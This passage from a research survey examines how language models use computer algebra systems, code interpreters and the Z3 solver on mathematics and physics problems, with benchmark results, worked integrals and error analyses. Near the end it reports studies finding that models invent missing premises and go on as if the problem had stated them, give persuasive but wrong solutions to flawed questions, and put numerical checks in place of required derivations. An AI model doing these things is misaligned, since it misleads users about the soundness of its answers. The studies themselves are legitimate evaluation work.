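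Grading also used a CAS. Software extracted the final formula from each response and translated it into SymPy, using a language model when the standard translator failed. SymPy then compared the result with the reference answer by both symbolic simplification and numerical evaluation. Because SymPy can fail to recognize equal formulas and can have trouble with very large numbers, an answer counted as correct if it passed either comparison.

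About 6% of extracted answers were excluded because SymPy could not read or test them. Most of the unreadable ones were probably broken, so leaving them out may make the models that wrote them look better than they are.

### Scores with and without code

Each model with a code tool was tested twice, once with a prompt to assume it had no computer and once with a prompt to use Python, which gives access to SymPy. The scores are percentages of the whole set.

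| Model | Year | Without code | With code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 16.8 | 35.3 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2024 | 54.9 | 58.1 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 48.9 | 46.2 | −2.7 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 78.1 | 76.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 78.5 | 69.5 | −9.0 |

SymPy on its own, given the problems already in its notation, scored 39.2%. It solved all 100 seed problems, but that reflects how Shalyt and colleagues chose them and doesn't measure its ability in calculus generally. Its accuracy fell more on the altered versions than the average model's did. Computer algebra systems have particular trouble with letters, and several times a system solved a seed problem but failed once letters were added.

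Variants of one seed resemble each other, so the 35,368 problems carry less information than the same number of independent problems would. Allowing for this, the margin of error on a total score is about 2.4 points either way. The small changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are therefore hard to interpret, but the gain for GPT-4o and the loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash are well outside the margin. Running the test on o4-mini cost $799 without code and $1,849 with it, for no improvement.

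GPT-4o gained most on hypergeometric functions, where its score rose from 16.3% to 49.6%. One seed in that group is ₂F₁(1, 1; 2; −1), which equals 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯ = ln 2. A CAS has many such reductions built in, while a model has to remember the reduction or derive it from the series.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones have overtaken them. Their ranking matters less than the effect of using code, which roughly doubled a weak model's score but didn't improve the scores of the best ones.

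### An integral that needed both

GPT-4o, SymPy, Mathematica and WolframAlpha each failed to solve one ASyMOB problem. GPT-4o considered a substitution that works but still reached a wrong answer. Shalyt and colleagues then told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution first and write code for the simplified version. Mathematica ran that code and solved the problem.

The problem appears to be a version, with extra letters, of a seed in the published dataset, *ASyMOB Algebraic Symbolic Mathematical Operations Benchmark*. The seed is

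∫ x(4 + 3x) / (2(1 + x + x⁴)√(1 + x)) dx.

The useful substitution is u = x²/√(1 + x). Differentiating it gives

du = x(4 + 3x) / (2(1 + x)√(1 + x)) dx.

1 + u² = 1 + x⁴/(1 + x) = (1 + x + x⁴)/(1 + x). Dividing du by 1 + u² cancels a factor of 1 + x and leaves the original integrand. The integral is therefore ∫ du/(1 + u²) = arctan(u), so the answer is arctan(x²/√(1 + x)).

Almost all the difficulty lies in finding u = x²/√(1 + x). This expression doesn't appear in the integrand, and the only hint is that dividing 1 + x + x⁴ by 1 + x gives a square plus one. After that, the rest is routine algebra and a table entry. Finding u is operation selection, which the CAS could not do here. The example supports Meadows, James and Freitas on that point, but only weakly, because it is one integral and a person told GPT-4o to simplify before computing, which is itself part of the plan.

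Slides by Belyy et al. (2026) contain a similar case with the roles reversed. The integrand was x³ multiplied by logarithms of 2 + x and 3 + x. The CAS failed to integrate it, and the language model gave a wrong answer. The next step was to rewrite x³ in powers of x + 2, the argument of the first logarithm, as (x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8. The CAS confirmed that the two integrals were equal, and the model then solved the new one.

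In the same work, the CAS also checks proposed answers by differentiating them, which is far easier than integrating. This check would have revealed a grading error in GHOSTS, an earlier benchmark, where an answer that integrated x⁷ to x⁸/7 received full marks. The derivative of x⁸/7 is 8x⁷/7, so the denominator should have been 8.

### Writing the whole solution as a SymPy program

ASyMOB gives the model a finished formula, whereas *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) returned to contest problems stated in words and asked models to write the entire solution as one Python script that uses SymPy. The prompt requires the model to explain its steps in comments, state its assumptions about each symbol, and add checks that stop the script if, say, a length comes out negative. A variant called SymCode+ sends any error message back to the model for another attempt, usually up to two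 or three times. The model gets no other help, while MathSensei adds web search.

In one problem, a triangle has AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8, with squares ABQR and BCST drawn outside it, and the task is to find the length of QT. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, put A at (0, 0) and B at (4, 0) and gave SymPy two equations for the position (p, q) of C:

p² + q² = 64 and (p − 4)² + q² = 36.

SymPy returned p = 11/2 and q = ±3√15/2. The script kept the positive value, which puts the triangle above AB and the square ABQR below it, so Q is (4, −4). Rotating BC 90° about B, away from the triangle, gives T = (4 + 3√15/2, −3/2). Then QT² = 135/4 + 25/4 = 40, so QT = 2√10. The chain-of-thought answer was a longer, incorrect expression. In this solution, the model chose the coordinates and decided which way each square faces, and SymPy did the algebra.

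The table gives accuracy in percent for chain of thought, SymCode and SymCode+, in that order. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the AIME column covers the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 61.2 / 64.4 / 68.8 | 34.4 / 31.2 / 36.8 | 20.0 / 25.0 / 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4 / 90.8 / 91.4 | 63.2 / 76.8 / 80.0 | 51.6 / 61.7 / 65.0 |
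| GPT-OSS (20B) | 88.4 / 90.4 / 93.2 | 22.4 / 35.2 / 38.4 | 11.6 / 18.3 / 21.6 |

SymCode's largest gain over chain of thought without retries was 13.6 points, for GPT-5-nano on OlympiadBench, and retries raised it to 16.8. SymCode gained 8.8 points there over another prose method, which scored 68.0% by having the model explore several lines of reasoning and drop the weak ones. On MATH-500, where GPT-5-nano already solved 93.4% of problems by chain of thought, SymCode lowered its score.

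Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also removed parts of the system one after another and retested GPT-5-nano on AIME. The score fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without retries, to 58.5% when they also removed the checks inside the script, and to 48.3% when they replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python. This last drop was the largest and left the model slightly below chain of thought. Exact algebra therefore accounts for much of the benefit, although the ten-point drop is only about six of the 60 problems.

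The types of errors changed as well. When GPT-5-nano worked in prose on AIME, exploring several lines of reasoning, 41.4% of its errors were arithmetic and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misreading the problem and 31.3% from misusing the SymPy library. In one script, SymPy correctly returned two pairs of numbers as solutions, but the script then tried to add the pairs as if they were single numbers, and Python stopped with an error.

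Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues present this as a move from hidden reasoning errors to visible programming errors. That is true of misused library calls, which usually trigger a message that the model can act on. But the larger group of errors stays hidden, because a script that solves the wrong problem runs without an error message, as does a mistranslated constraint in Z3.

### Why weaker models gain most

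A CAS, like any solver, helps only if using it succeeds more often than the model's own working. On ASyMOB, success with the CAS also depends on whether it can solve the problem, and SymPy alone solved 39.2%. GPT-4o solved only 16.8% unaided, so it could more than double its score just by passing each formula to SymPy. With code it solved 35.3%, which is close to SymPy's own result.

o4-mini solved 78.1% unaided, so passing every formula straight to SymPy would cut its score in half. Its actual score with code was 76.1%, so it must have kept doing much of the mathematics itself or reshaped problems before passing them on. The problems a strong model still fails on tend to be hard for the CAS too.

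The models that gain most from a computer algebra system are better at writing code than at algebra. A model that is weak at algebra won't benefit if it can't write a working program. On OlympiadBench, Llama 3.2 scored lower with SymCode than with chain of thought, and it needed at least one retry on more than 28% of problems. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, which write better code, each gained more than 12 points.

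In the run with code, ASyMOB told models to use Python on every problem, including problems they could solve more reliably by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have lost some of its nine points by following that instruction.

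## Deciding when to call a tool and what to do with its answer

Outside tests like ASyMOB, a model usually decides whether and when to run code and how much weight to give the result.

### The loop

Suppose a model must find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. It can reason in words that the squared distance to a point on the curve is x² + (x²/2 − 9)², then write a few lines of Python that use SymPy to find the minimum. The model pauses while the software carries out this tool call. It then reads the output, 17, and either gives the answer or writes another program.

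In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained models to work this way. In each round the model reads the problem and everything written so far, writes some reasoning and a program, then receives the program's output. The loop stops when the reasoning contains a final answer in an agreed format, or after three rounds. PAL and SymCode have the model write the whole program before it sees any result.

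Gou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 models on the same MATH problems in different formats. The models that mixed reasoning and code, called ToRA, scored 29.0 points higher than those that wrote only text and 6.7 points higher than those that wrote only programs. With GPT-4, which they prompted but did not train, the gains were 19.1 and 9.8 points. Repeated tool calls can't explain much of the ToRA models' gains, because they averaged only 1.02 rounds of calls per problem. The gain over programs alone probably comes from planning in words before writing the code and interpreting the output afterward.

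Later systems made the loop more like a programmer's notebook. The system in *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps variables and functions in memory between calls, so a second program can build on the first. It also returns only the last line of each error message to the model, to save space.

### Learning from worked examples and from rewards

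Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the training problems of GSM8K and MATH in the mixed format and kept about 16,000 solutions with correct answers. They then taught smaller models the loop by training them to reproduce the reasoning and code in these solutions, but not the outputs, which come from the interpreter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 44.6% on MATH, 22 points more than the best open model of the time, which was ten times larger. However, a model trained this way mostly copies GPT-4's choices about when to write code.

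Reinforcement learning lets the model learn for itself when to call a tool. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and first trained it on worked solutions in which code had replaced the hand calculation. The model then attempted problems with a live interpreter and received +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no extra reward for using code.

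The model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME before any training, 40.9% after the worked examples and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. The same model reached 40.0% when both stages used only text. The AIME has only 30 problems a year. On the 2025 papers, the lead over text-only training was smaller, 49.3% to 36.7%.

Rewarding correct final answers can teach a model when to call a tool, because helpful calls appear more often among the correct attempts. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and uses code in eight of the attempts. Six of the attempts with code succeed, and two of the attempts without it succeed. Training then reinforces the eight correct attempts, six of which contain code, so the model becomes more likely to write code on similar problems. If code made no difference to the success rate, training would not push the model toward it.

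*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) skipped the worked examples and applied this kind of training directly to base models, which have only learned to predict text. The share of attempts that included code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, 14 percentage points above a model given the same training without tools. Deducting half a point from the reward when code failed to run did not help, perhaps because it encouraged the model to write very simple programs.

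Calling a tool earlier and more often is not necessarily better. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) added a small training bonus for correct solutions that called code early. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) into the solution to about 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not change. Agents that work with Lean can also call the wrong tool too often. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), some got stuck repeatedly searching the library for lemmas that don't exist.

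### What code makes possible in principle

Lin and Xu prove two theorems about what a code tool adds. Both compare two systems built on the same language model, only one of which can run programs.

In the proof of the first theorem, a problem requires the value of a function H whose output, for each new input, is a random string of m bits. The system with code runs H. The system without it has to guess, so for any solution y that contains the right string,

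P(y without code) = P(y with code) × 2^(−m).

For m = 256 the factor is about 10^(−77). The proof assumes that the tool is deterministic, that the model calls it correctly with reasonable probability, and that H cannot be worked out in text. Ordinary mathematics is different because a model can multiply two numbers in text, so the first theorem has little bearing on mathematical problems.

The second theorem is more relevant because it fixes the number of tokens a solution may use. A loop that checks n cases takes a few dozen tokens however large n is, while writing out each check in words takes tokens in proportion to n. Whatever the limit, the written version exceeds it when n is large enough. The limit in Lin and Xu's experiments was 16,384 tokens, so if each check took ten tokens, the written version would reach it after about 1,600 cases.

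This argument counts tokens but not the time the program takes to run. It also treats two solutions as the same strategy only if they use the same algorithm. A model that can't add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one can still find the sum with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't carry out some strategies without code, but it may still be able to find the answer another way.

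One of Lin and Xu's examples shows the difference. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, with a and b different, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), each up to 100, is this possible? The model set x = a/(a + b) and derived the equation

m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

The model then wrote a loop that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution, and the program returned 940. Checking the pairs in text would take 100,000 tokens at ten tokens per pair. But the problem can be solved without code. The left side is a convex function of x, with values nπ/6 at x = 0 and mπ/6 at x = 1. A short argument from there shows that the equation has a suitable solution exactly when one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs.

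The program also relies on the model's equation, which holds only if the center of the circle lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides 1, 1 and about 1.97 has its corners on a circle of radius about 2.97 whose center is outside the triangle, so the pair (2, 1) qualifies too. The loop misses this pair and nine others like it.

Lin and Xu also tested their claims on 512 hard competition problems. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to use code solved 51.3% at the first attempt, against 35.9% for the original model reasoning in text. When a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded, the scores were 82.0% and 68.4%. The gap persisted, so the code model's advantage went beyond correcting occasional slips. But that model had also had extra reinforcement learning, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of using code.

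### The same model with and without code

Cleaner comparisons test the same model on the same problems with and without an interpreter. The table includes results from *From Proof to Program*, which compared seven models on 1,000 contest problems chosen because Python would help but not be enough to solve them. It also includes a result from *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 questions that often draw on recent research papers. Scores are percentages.

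| Model | Test | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Contest problems | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| o4-mini | Contest problems | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5 | Contest problems | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmarks in Leipzig | 68 | 90 |

o4-mini's 19-point gain is striking because code gave the stronger models no benefit on ASyMOB. The type of problem may explain the difference. Many contest problems can be solved by trying every case or searching for a pattern, while ASyMOB asks for the exact form of a single integral or limit.

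The 22-point gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest in the table and far exceeds GPT-5.2's small gain on EternalMath, but the run with code also used a higher reasoning setting. Both runs had web search. Without code, the model often used its token budget on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions, half of its 32 failures, so the token limit mattered in practice.

For strong models, the gap has largely closed on routine calculation. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding a solution from carrying it out by giving the model a sketch of the solution. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 attempts within the shortest reasoning allowance and 168 within eight times that allowance. In the product model this puts e at about 0.95 or higher, so even perfect execution could add only a few points. The separation was more useful for predicting the scores of Claude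 Opus, which still failed some problems during execution.

Code still helps with large searches. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models to construct mathematical objects, which a program checks and compares with the best published ones. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored higher with code and web access than without them. Some of that improvement may have come from the web, though the prompts gave no reference values. Formal proof is another exception. Without library search or a way to run their code, both models tested in *AutoformBench* (2026) solved only 1 of 72 Lean problems.

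### How tool use goes wrong

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, gave GPT-4o-mini a fixed list of 26 SymPy functions to call instead of letting it write code. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems in intermediate algebra and precalculus, accuracy rose from 19% to 32%. They sorted the 68 failures into ten types, seven of which involved the tools.

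| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calling a general equation solver where the problem needed Lagrange multipliers |
| Bad input | Giving an angle in degrees to a function that expects radians |
| Tool not called | Simplifying by hand and making an algebra mistake |
| Output ignored | Receiving the solution of sin 6x + cos 4x = 0, then working it out again by hand and getting it wrong |
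| No suitable tool | Having no function for vector projections or for counting arrangements |
| Lost precision | Receiving 5.9996 − 0.088i where the answer was 6, and not rounding it |
| Solver limit | Getting no exact real root for 9x³ − 20x = 8√2 |

The remaining types were mistakes in reasoning, needlessly complicated methods, and correct answers in the wrong format.

The last row of the table shows a solver limit that a better choice of step would have avoided. Substituting x = √2·y turns the equation into 9y³ − 10y − 4 = 0, which factors as (3y + 2)(3y² − 2y − 2) = 0 and gives x = −2√2/3 as one root. SymPy could easily have solved the new equation, but the model had to supply the substitution.

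A model that writes its own code is less likely to lack a suitable tool, but it can make programming mistakes. Gou and colleagues reviewed 100 failures of their ToRA models on MATH. Ten involved inappropriate tool use, nine were syntax errors and nine were runtime errors. Reasoning errors were more common, at 38, and another 21 came from misread diagrams.

Models trained by reinforcement learning still often ignore tool output. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the audited model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result, and in more than half of these conflicts the model kept its own answer. Sometimes it rejected a correct result, as on the distance problem, where the code returned 17 and the model answered 18. Such cases made up at least 15% of errors for every model on every test.

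The opposite mistake, trusting a tool's wrong answer, is also common. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a code interpreter, then secretly changed each number in its output by between 1% and 100%, sometimes reversing the sign. The models reported the false number 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without a tool. Rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. A real interpreter doesn't alter its results, so the experiment stands in for a program that runs without errors but calculates the wrong quantity.

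These findings are compatible, since the right response depends on which source is more reliable. Let r be the chance that the model's own reasoning is right and c the chance that its program is right, and assume the two are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the program is

c(1 − r) / (c(1 − r) + r(1 − c)).

With r = 0.7 and c = 0.9, this is 79%, and the model should trust the program. With r = 0.95 and c = 0.8, it is 17%, and the model should look for the mistake in its code. A model that always sides with the tool, or always with itself, will therefore get some of these cases wrong.

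Xu and colleagues estimate how reliable the program is from the probabilities the model assigned to the code's tokens. If the average probability is above a threshold, the software tells the model to accept the output, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models, with no further training. Models can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a false tool result. Yang and colleagues found that prompting models to verify tool results made this less likely, while accuracy with correct results stayed about the same.

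### Testing a conjecture on small cases

A program can also help a model choose its next step. For example, a program that adds the first few odd numbers gives running totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². The model then has a statement to prove, and induction is an obvious way to prove it.

Lin and Xu give a harder example. It involves the two cubics pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r, where p, q, r and s are positive numbers. The problem is to find the largest λ such that, whatever the four numbers, at least one of the cubics has a root a + bi with |b|/|a| ≥ λ.

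The model first set all four numbers to 1, which makes the largest ratio √3, so λ can't exceed √3. It then used Python to find the roots of the first cubic for three other choices. The largest ratios were about 5.8 and 4.9, and infinite for the third. Since none fell below √3, the model stopped looking for a lower value and set out to prove that √3 is always achievable. That was the right decision, and √3 is the correct answer.

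Lin and Xu describe the proof as rigorous, but it depends on the false claim that every non-real root has a ratio above √3. If p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 1.505 and s = 1.01, the first cubic is (z + 1)(z² + 2z + 1.01), and its non-real roots, −1 ± 0.1i, have a ratio of 0.1. The model had treated 4qa as positive, but a can be negative. Its numerical tests didn't reveal the mistake because they all used p = q = 1.

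A correct proof needs both cubics. If every root of the first has a ratio below √3, then qr > ps, and if every root of the second does, then ps > qr. These inequalities can't both hold, so at least one root of one of the cubics has a ratio of √3 or more.

It seems common for models to reach a correct answer with numerical checks instead of a proof. *From Proof to Program* includes a manual review of ten solutions from each of seven models. All had correct answers, but they were chosen because automatic measures had flagged their reasoning. In 54.3% of them, the model used code in place of a derivation the problem required. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning, as judged by another model, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its 24.6% without code.

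## Choosing premises and operations

A tool call can correct errors in what a model has written down, but it seldom corrects omissions. Physics derivations omit a lot, because many formulas hold only under conditions that physicists know and don't bother to repeat. For example, a student might conclude from F = ma that m = F/a. Force and acceleration are vectors, and division by a vector is undefined, so the formula holds only for their magnitudes.

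### The claim and the study behind it

Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) argued in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions* that unstated assumptions of this kind determine which steps a derivation may take. On this view, a model that gets a derivation wrong has often chosen the wrong premise or operation. They therefore doubted that a solver would be enough and proposed using knowledge bases as well.

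One dataset contains derivations from several areas of physics, written in several notations. Each prompt gives the premises and the target equation, and the model has to write the steps in between. Adding synthetic worked examples to the prompt raised the models' scores.

Meadows, James and Freitas then progressively removed supporting premises from the prompts. The quality of the derivations fell, but not in proportion to the number of premises removed.

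The kind of mistake matters more here than the fall in quality. The models mostly ignored the physical context and worked backwards from the target equation, which they could do because it was in the prompt. A model working this way rearranges the premises until they resemble the goal, then fills the remaining gap with a step that the premises don't justify.

### A missing one-half

The harmonic oscillator, a standard model of a vibrating particle, shows how one unstated assumption changes an answer. If the particle has mass m and angular frequency ω, its energy is

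H = p²/(2m) + mω²x²/2,

where x is position and p is momentum. Textbooks on quantum mechanics then define

a = (mωx + ip)/√(2ħmω) and a† = (mωx − ip)/√(2ħmω),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and express the product a†a in terms of H. Multiplying out gives

a†a = (m²ω²x² + p²)/(2ħmω) + i(xp − px)/(2ħ).

The first term is H/(ħω). If x and p were ordinary numbers, the second term would be zero. In quantum mechanics they are operators, which act on a function one after the other, and their order matters: xp − px = iħ. The second term is therefore i · iħ/(2ħ) = −1/2, and

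a†a = H/(ħω) − 1/2.

The smallest possible value of a†a is 0, so the lowest energy of the oscillator is ħω/2. Without the −1/2, the lowest energy would incorrectly be zero.

SymPy treats symbols as commuting unless they are declared otherwise. A model that enters a and a† with plain symbols and multiplies them gets H/(ħω). SymPy gives no error message because the algebra is correct for commuting symbols. If the model declares x and p as noncommuting, SymPy returns a longer formula that still contains xp − px. To finish, the model must supply the rule xp − px = iħ.

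That rule doesn't have to come from a knowledge base. A model that remembers that momentum turns a function f into −iħf′ can have the CAS work it out, because the product rule gives

x(−iħf′) + iħ(xf)′ = iħf.

But unless the model first detects that the order might matter, nothing prompts it to search a knowledge base, which is a difficulty for the remedy that Meadows, James and Freitas propose.

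A computer algebra system can still expose a step written only to reach the stated goal. Suppose the prompt gives the goal but omits the commutation rule, and the model multiplies out as if x and p were numbers, reaches H/(ħω), and then writes −1/2 in the last line. Subtracting the second-to-last line from the last in SymPy gives −1/2 instead of 0, so the last step is unjustified. SymPy can't supply the reason the −1/2 belongs there.

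### What the study leaves untested

Meadows, James and Freitas did not measure how often a wrong assumption makes a solver fail in this way. They used no solver or knowledge base, so their scores are for language models working alone. They cite Liu and Yao (2024) for their point about solvers, but that work concerns training data. Their own study dates from 2024, and newer models have since outperformed the ones it tested.

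The fall in quality also has two possible explanations. The model may fail to recall a premise it needs, or it may recall the premise and still choose a wrong step. A knowledge base would help mainly with the first problem.

*Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions* (Meadows, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, deals more directly with operation selection. It used a symbolic engine to write derivations by applying randomly chosen operations to a starting equation. The engine only produced training and test data and did not help any model solve a problem. One prompt defines q(a) = e^a and G(a) = −e^a + dq/da, then asks the model to derive −e^a + dq/da = 0 and finally to obtain e^(G(a)) = 1. The middle equation indicates that the model should differentiate q, after which the two terms cancel, G is zero and e^0 = 1.

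When Meadows, Valentino and Freitas removed such intermediate equations, GPT-4 made 1000% more reasoning errors by their manual count, though a rise this large can come from a small initial number of errors. The missing equations were all results of differentiating or integrating, so a CAS could have computed every one of them if the model had called it. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 failed to choose the right operation or carried it out wrongly, and a CAS would fix only the second problem.

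### A logic solver that had every premise

Systems in the EXACT 2026 competition answered questions about university regulations and solved physics problems, using language models of at most 8 billion parameters. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built on a 4-billion-parameter model. For the regulation questions, the model receives a question with a numbered list of premises and translates them into constraints for the Z3 solver.

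Z3 then decides the answer with two tests. Suppose the premises are that students with a grade average of at least 3.2 qualify for a scholarship, that Linh's average is 3.4, and that Linh lives on campus, and the question is whether Linh qualifies. The program adds "Linh does not qualify" to the premises, and Z3 finds a contradiction, so the answer is yes. If adding "Linh qualifies" had produced the contradiction, the answer would be no. If neither addition had produced one, the premises would not settle the question and the answer would be "uncertain".

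The competition also scored the list of premises each system cited in support. In Linh's case, only the first two premises belong on that list. A system that cites all three includes both, but only two-thirds of its list is correct, so its combined score is 0.8.

In the first round, the system made 14 mistakes on 25 regulation questions. In 10 of them the answer was right but the cited premises were wrong, and in the other 4 the answer was wrong. Tran and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is choosing premises rather than deduction.

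This supports the 2024 claim less than it seems to. The system received all the premises it needed, and Z3 had already reached the right verdict before the model listed its citations, so the errors were in reporting the relevant premises rather than finding them. Z3 could help with reporting too, because it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of conditions that contradict each other. In Linh's case, that core would contain the two relevant premises. Tran and colleagues leave linking the Z3 program more closely to the citations for future work. When two rules lead to the same conclusion, several cores may exist, so the one Z3 returns might not always match the official list.

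The pattern also changed after the first round. The team fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning and refined the rest of the system, and in the second round it made 2 premise errors and gave 3 wrong answers. In the final, which had only six regulation questions, it made 3 premise errors and gave 1 wrong answer. The rounds used different questions, and all these counts are small.

The physics results suggest the opposite. These problems supplied no premises, so the model had to recall the relevant laws and write a Python program. It answered all 55 correctly over the three rounds. Its prompt contained unit conventions, constants and reminders of common formulas, which amount to a small fixed knowledge base. Most problems covered introductory circuits and electrostatics, and only the final number was graded. Within that range, even a small 2026 model chose physical laws reliably.

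### Naming the equation behind a step

A sharper test removes meaning altogether, so that a model can't rely on remembered mathematics. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, built chains of equal expressions from invented functions such as f and g, with a numbered list of equations as the only rules. In one of their examples, a step replaces f₄(a) with g₂(a, f₅(b)). Two of the equations on the list are

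E2: g(b, X) = h(X, f₄(a), d)

E6: f₄(X) = g₂(X, f₅(b)).

E6 justifies the step, with a in place of X. E2 can't produce the new expression, though it looks relevant because it contains f₄(a). Choosing E2 is a small failure of premise selection, like applying a theorem because its wording resembles the problem.

In one task, models received 200 such proofs with the equation numbers removed, half containing a planted error. For each of the 3,904 steps, the model had to name the equations that justify it or state that none do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that in the large majority of errors, the model correctly recognized that the step was valid but cited equations that did not justify it.

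In another task, models had to fill a gap of about 12 steps on average in each proof, choosing the operations as well as naming the premises. Only 7 of the 200 gaps were impossible to fill, and models could report that a gap was impossible by returning no steps.

| Model | Steps justified correctly | Proofs with every step correct | Gaps left empty, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 94% | 47 |
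| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 92% | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 79% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 70% | 71 |
| o3 | 96% | 67% | 96 |

Strong models almost always identify the right equation for a single step. The second column is lower because the proofs average nearly 20 steps. A model with an independent 98% chance of being right at each step would get 67% of such proofs entirely right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that, so its errors were concentrated in certain proofs.

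Filling gaps was much harder than justifying visible steps. GPT-5.1 justified 99% of the steps it was shown but offered nothing for 95 gaps, at least 88 of which it could have filled. The problems contained about 25 equations on average. If five of them applied at each step, there would be about 244 million possible twelve-step sequences. Models were also often overconfident in their answers, so a system can't rely on a model's stated doubt to decide when to call a solver.

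When both expressions in a step are given, a short program can identify which equation was applied, without error, by trying each candidate at each position. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used such a program for grading. A solver can therefore select premises when the candidates are few and formal and the step is already known. When the step is unknown, the program has to search, and no program can settle every such problem because it is undecidable in general whether one expression follows from another. Mathematicians also rarely start with 25 numbered candidates, and systems that search a library of lemmas have to narrow down a far longer list.

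### Which earlier facts a step used

Identifying the premises of a finished step is easier for models than choosing premises for the next one. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it. They asked models from 2024 to find these sets in worked solutions. GPT-4o found 94% of the reference premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, and Llama 3.1 70B found at least 96% on all four tests. The models also named premises that didn't belong, including about three in ten of the premises GPT-4o named on MATH. Another language model, o1-preview, wrote the reference sets, and a manual check of 71 steps found 4 disagreements.

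The definition separates two ways a step can go wrong. In the car problem, a model that writes (60 + x)/2 = 45 makes an error in that step. The next step, x = 30, follows correctly from the equation but is still false, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error. Everything a CAS computes from a wrong equation is an error of this second kind.

Models rarely notice such errors when they read a solution straight through. Llama 3.1 70B recognized 12% of accumulation errors in wrong GSM8K solutions when it judged each step with all the earlier steps in view. Mukherjee and colleagues then had it list each step's premises and check the step against those alone, while a simple program marked every step that depended on a wrong one. This raised the share of accumulation errors caught to 58% and the share of other errors caught from 61% to 75%, but the share of correct steps accepted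 fell from 97% to 89%.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou saw a related effect in newer models, which often make a faulty inference in the middle of a proof but reject the same inference when given it by itself. The models therefore already have much of the knowledge needed to avoid a bad step. A knowledge base would not add this knowledge, but checking each step separately might help the models use it.

### Problems with premises missing, in conflict or to spare

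How a model should handle a missing premise depends on who could supply it. The rule xp − px = iħ is in quantum mechanics textbooks, so a model that lacks it should look it up. If the car problem left out the fact that the driver returned by the same road, no knowledge base would contain the length of the journey home, so the model should ask the user.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes how models often invent a missing premise and continue as if the problem had stated it. The study's method, GRIL, trains a model over several turns of conversation, rewarding it for noticing the gap early and then using the information it receives. The training problems are existing mathematics questions with conditions deleted, which cover only a narrow range of what can be missing in practice.

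The same failure appears at research level. *Soohak*, a benchmark curated by mathematicians, includes questions that reviewers rejected for logical flaws or missing assumptions. A response must identify the defect to earn credit, so refusing to answer is not enough. According to *Soohak* (2026), a common failure at this level is a persuasive but incorrect solution to a question that has no answer. Such solutions are hard to catch because they give no sign that the question was faulty.

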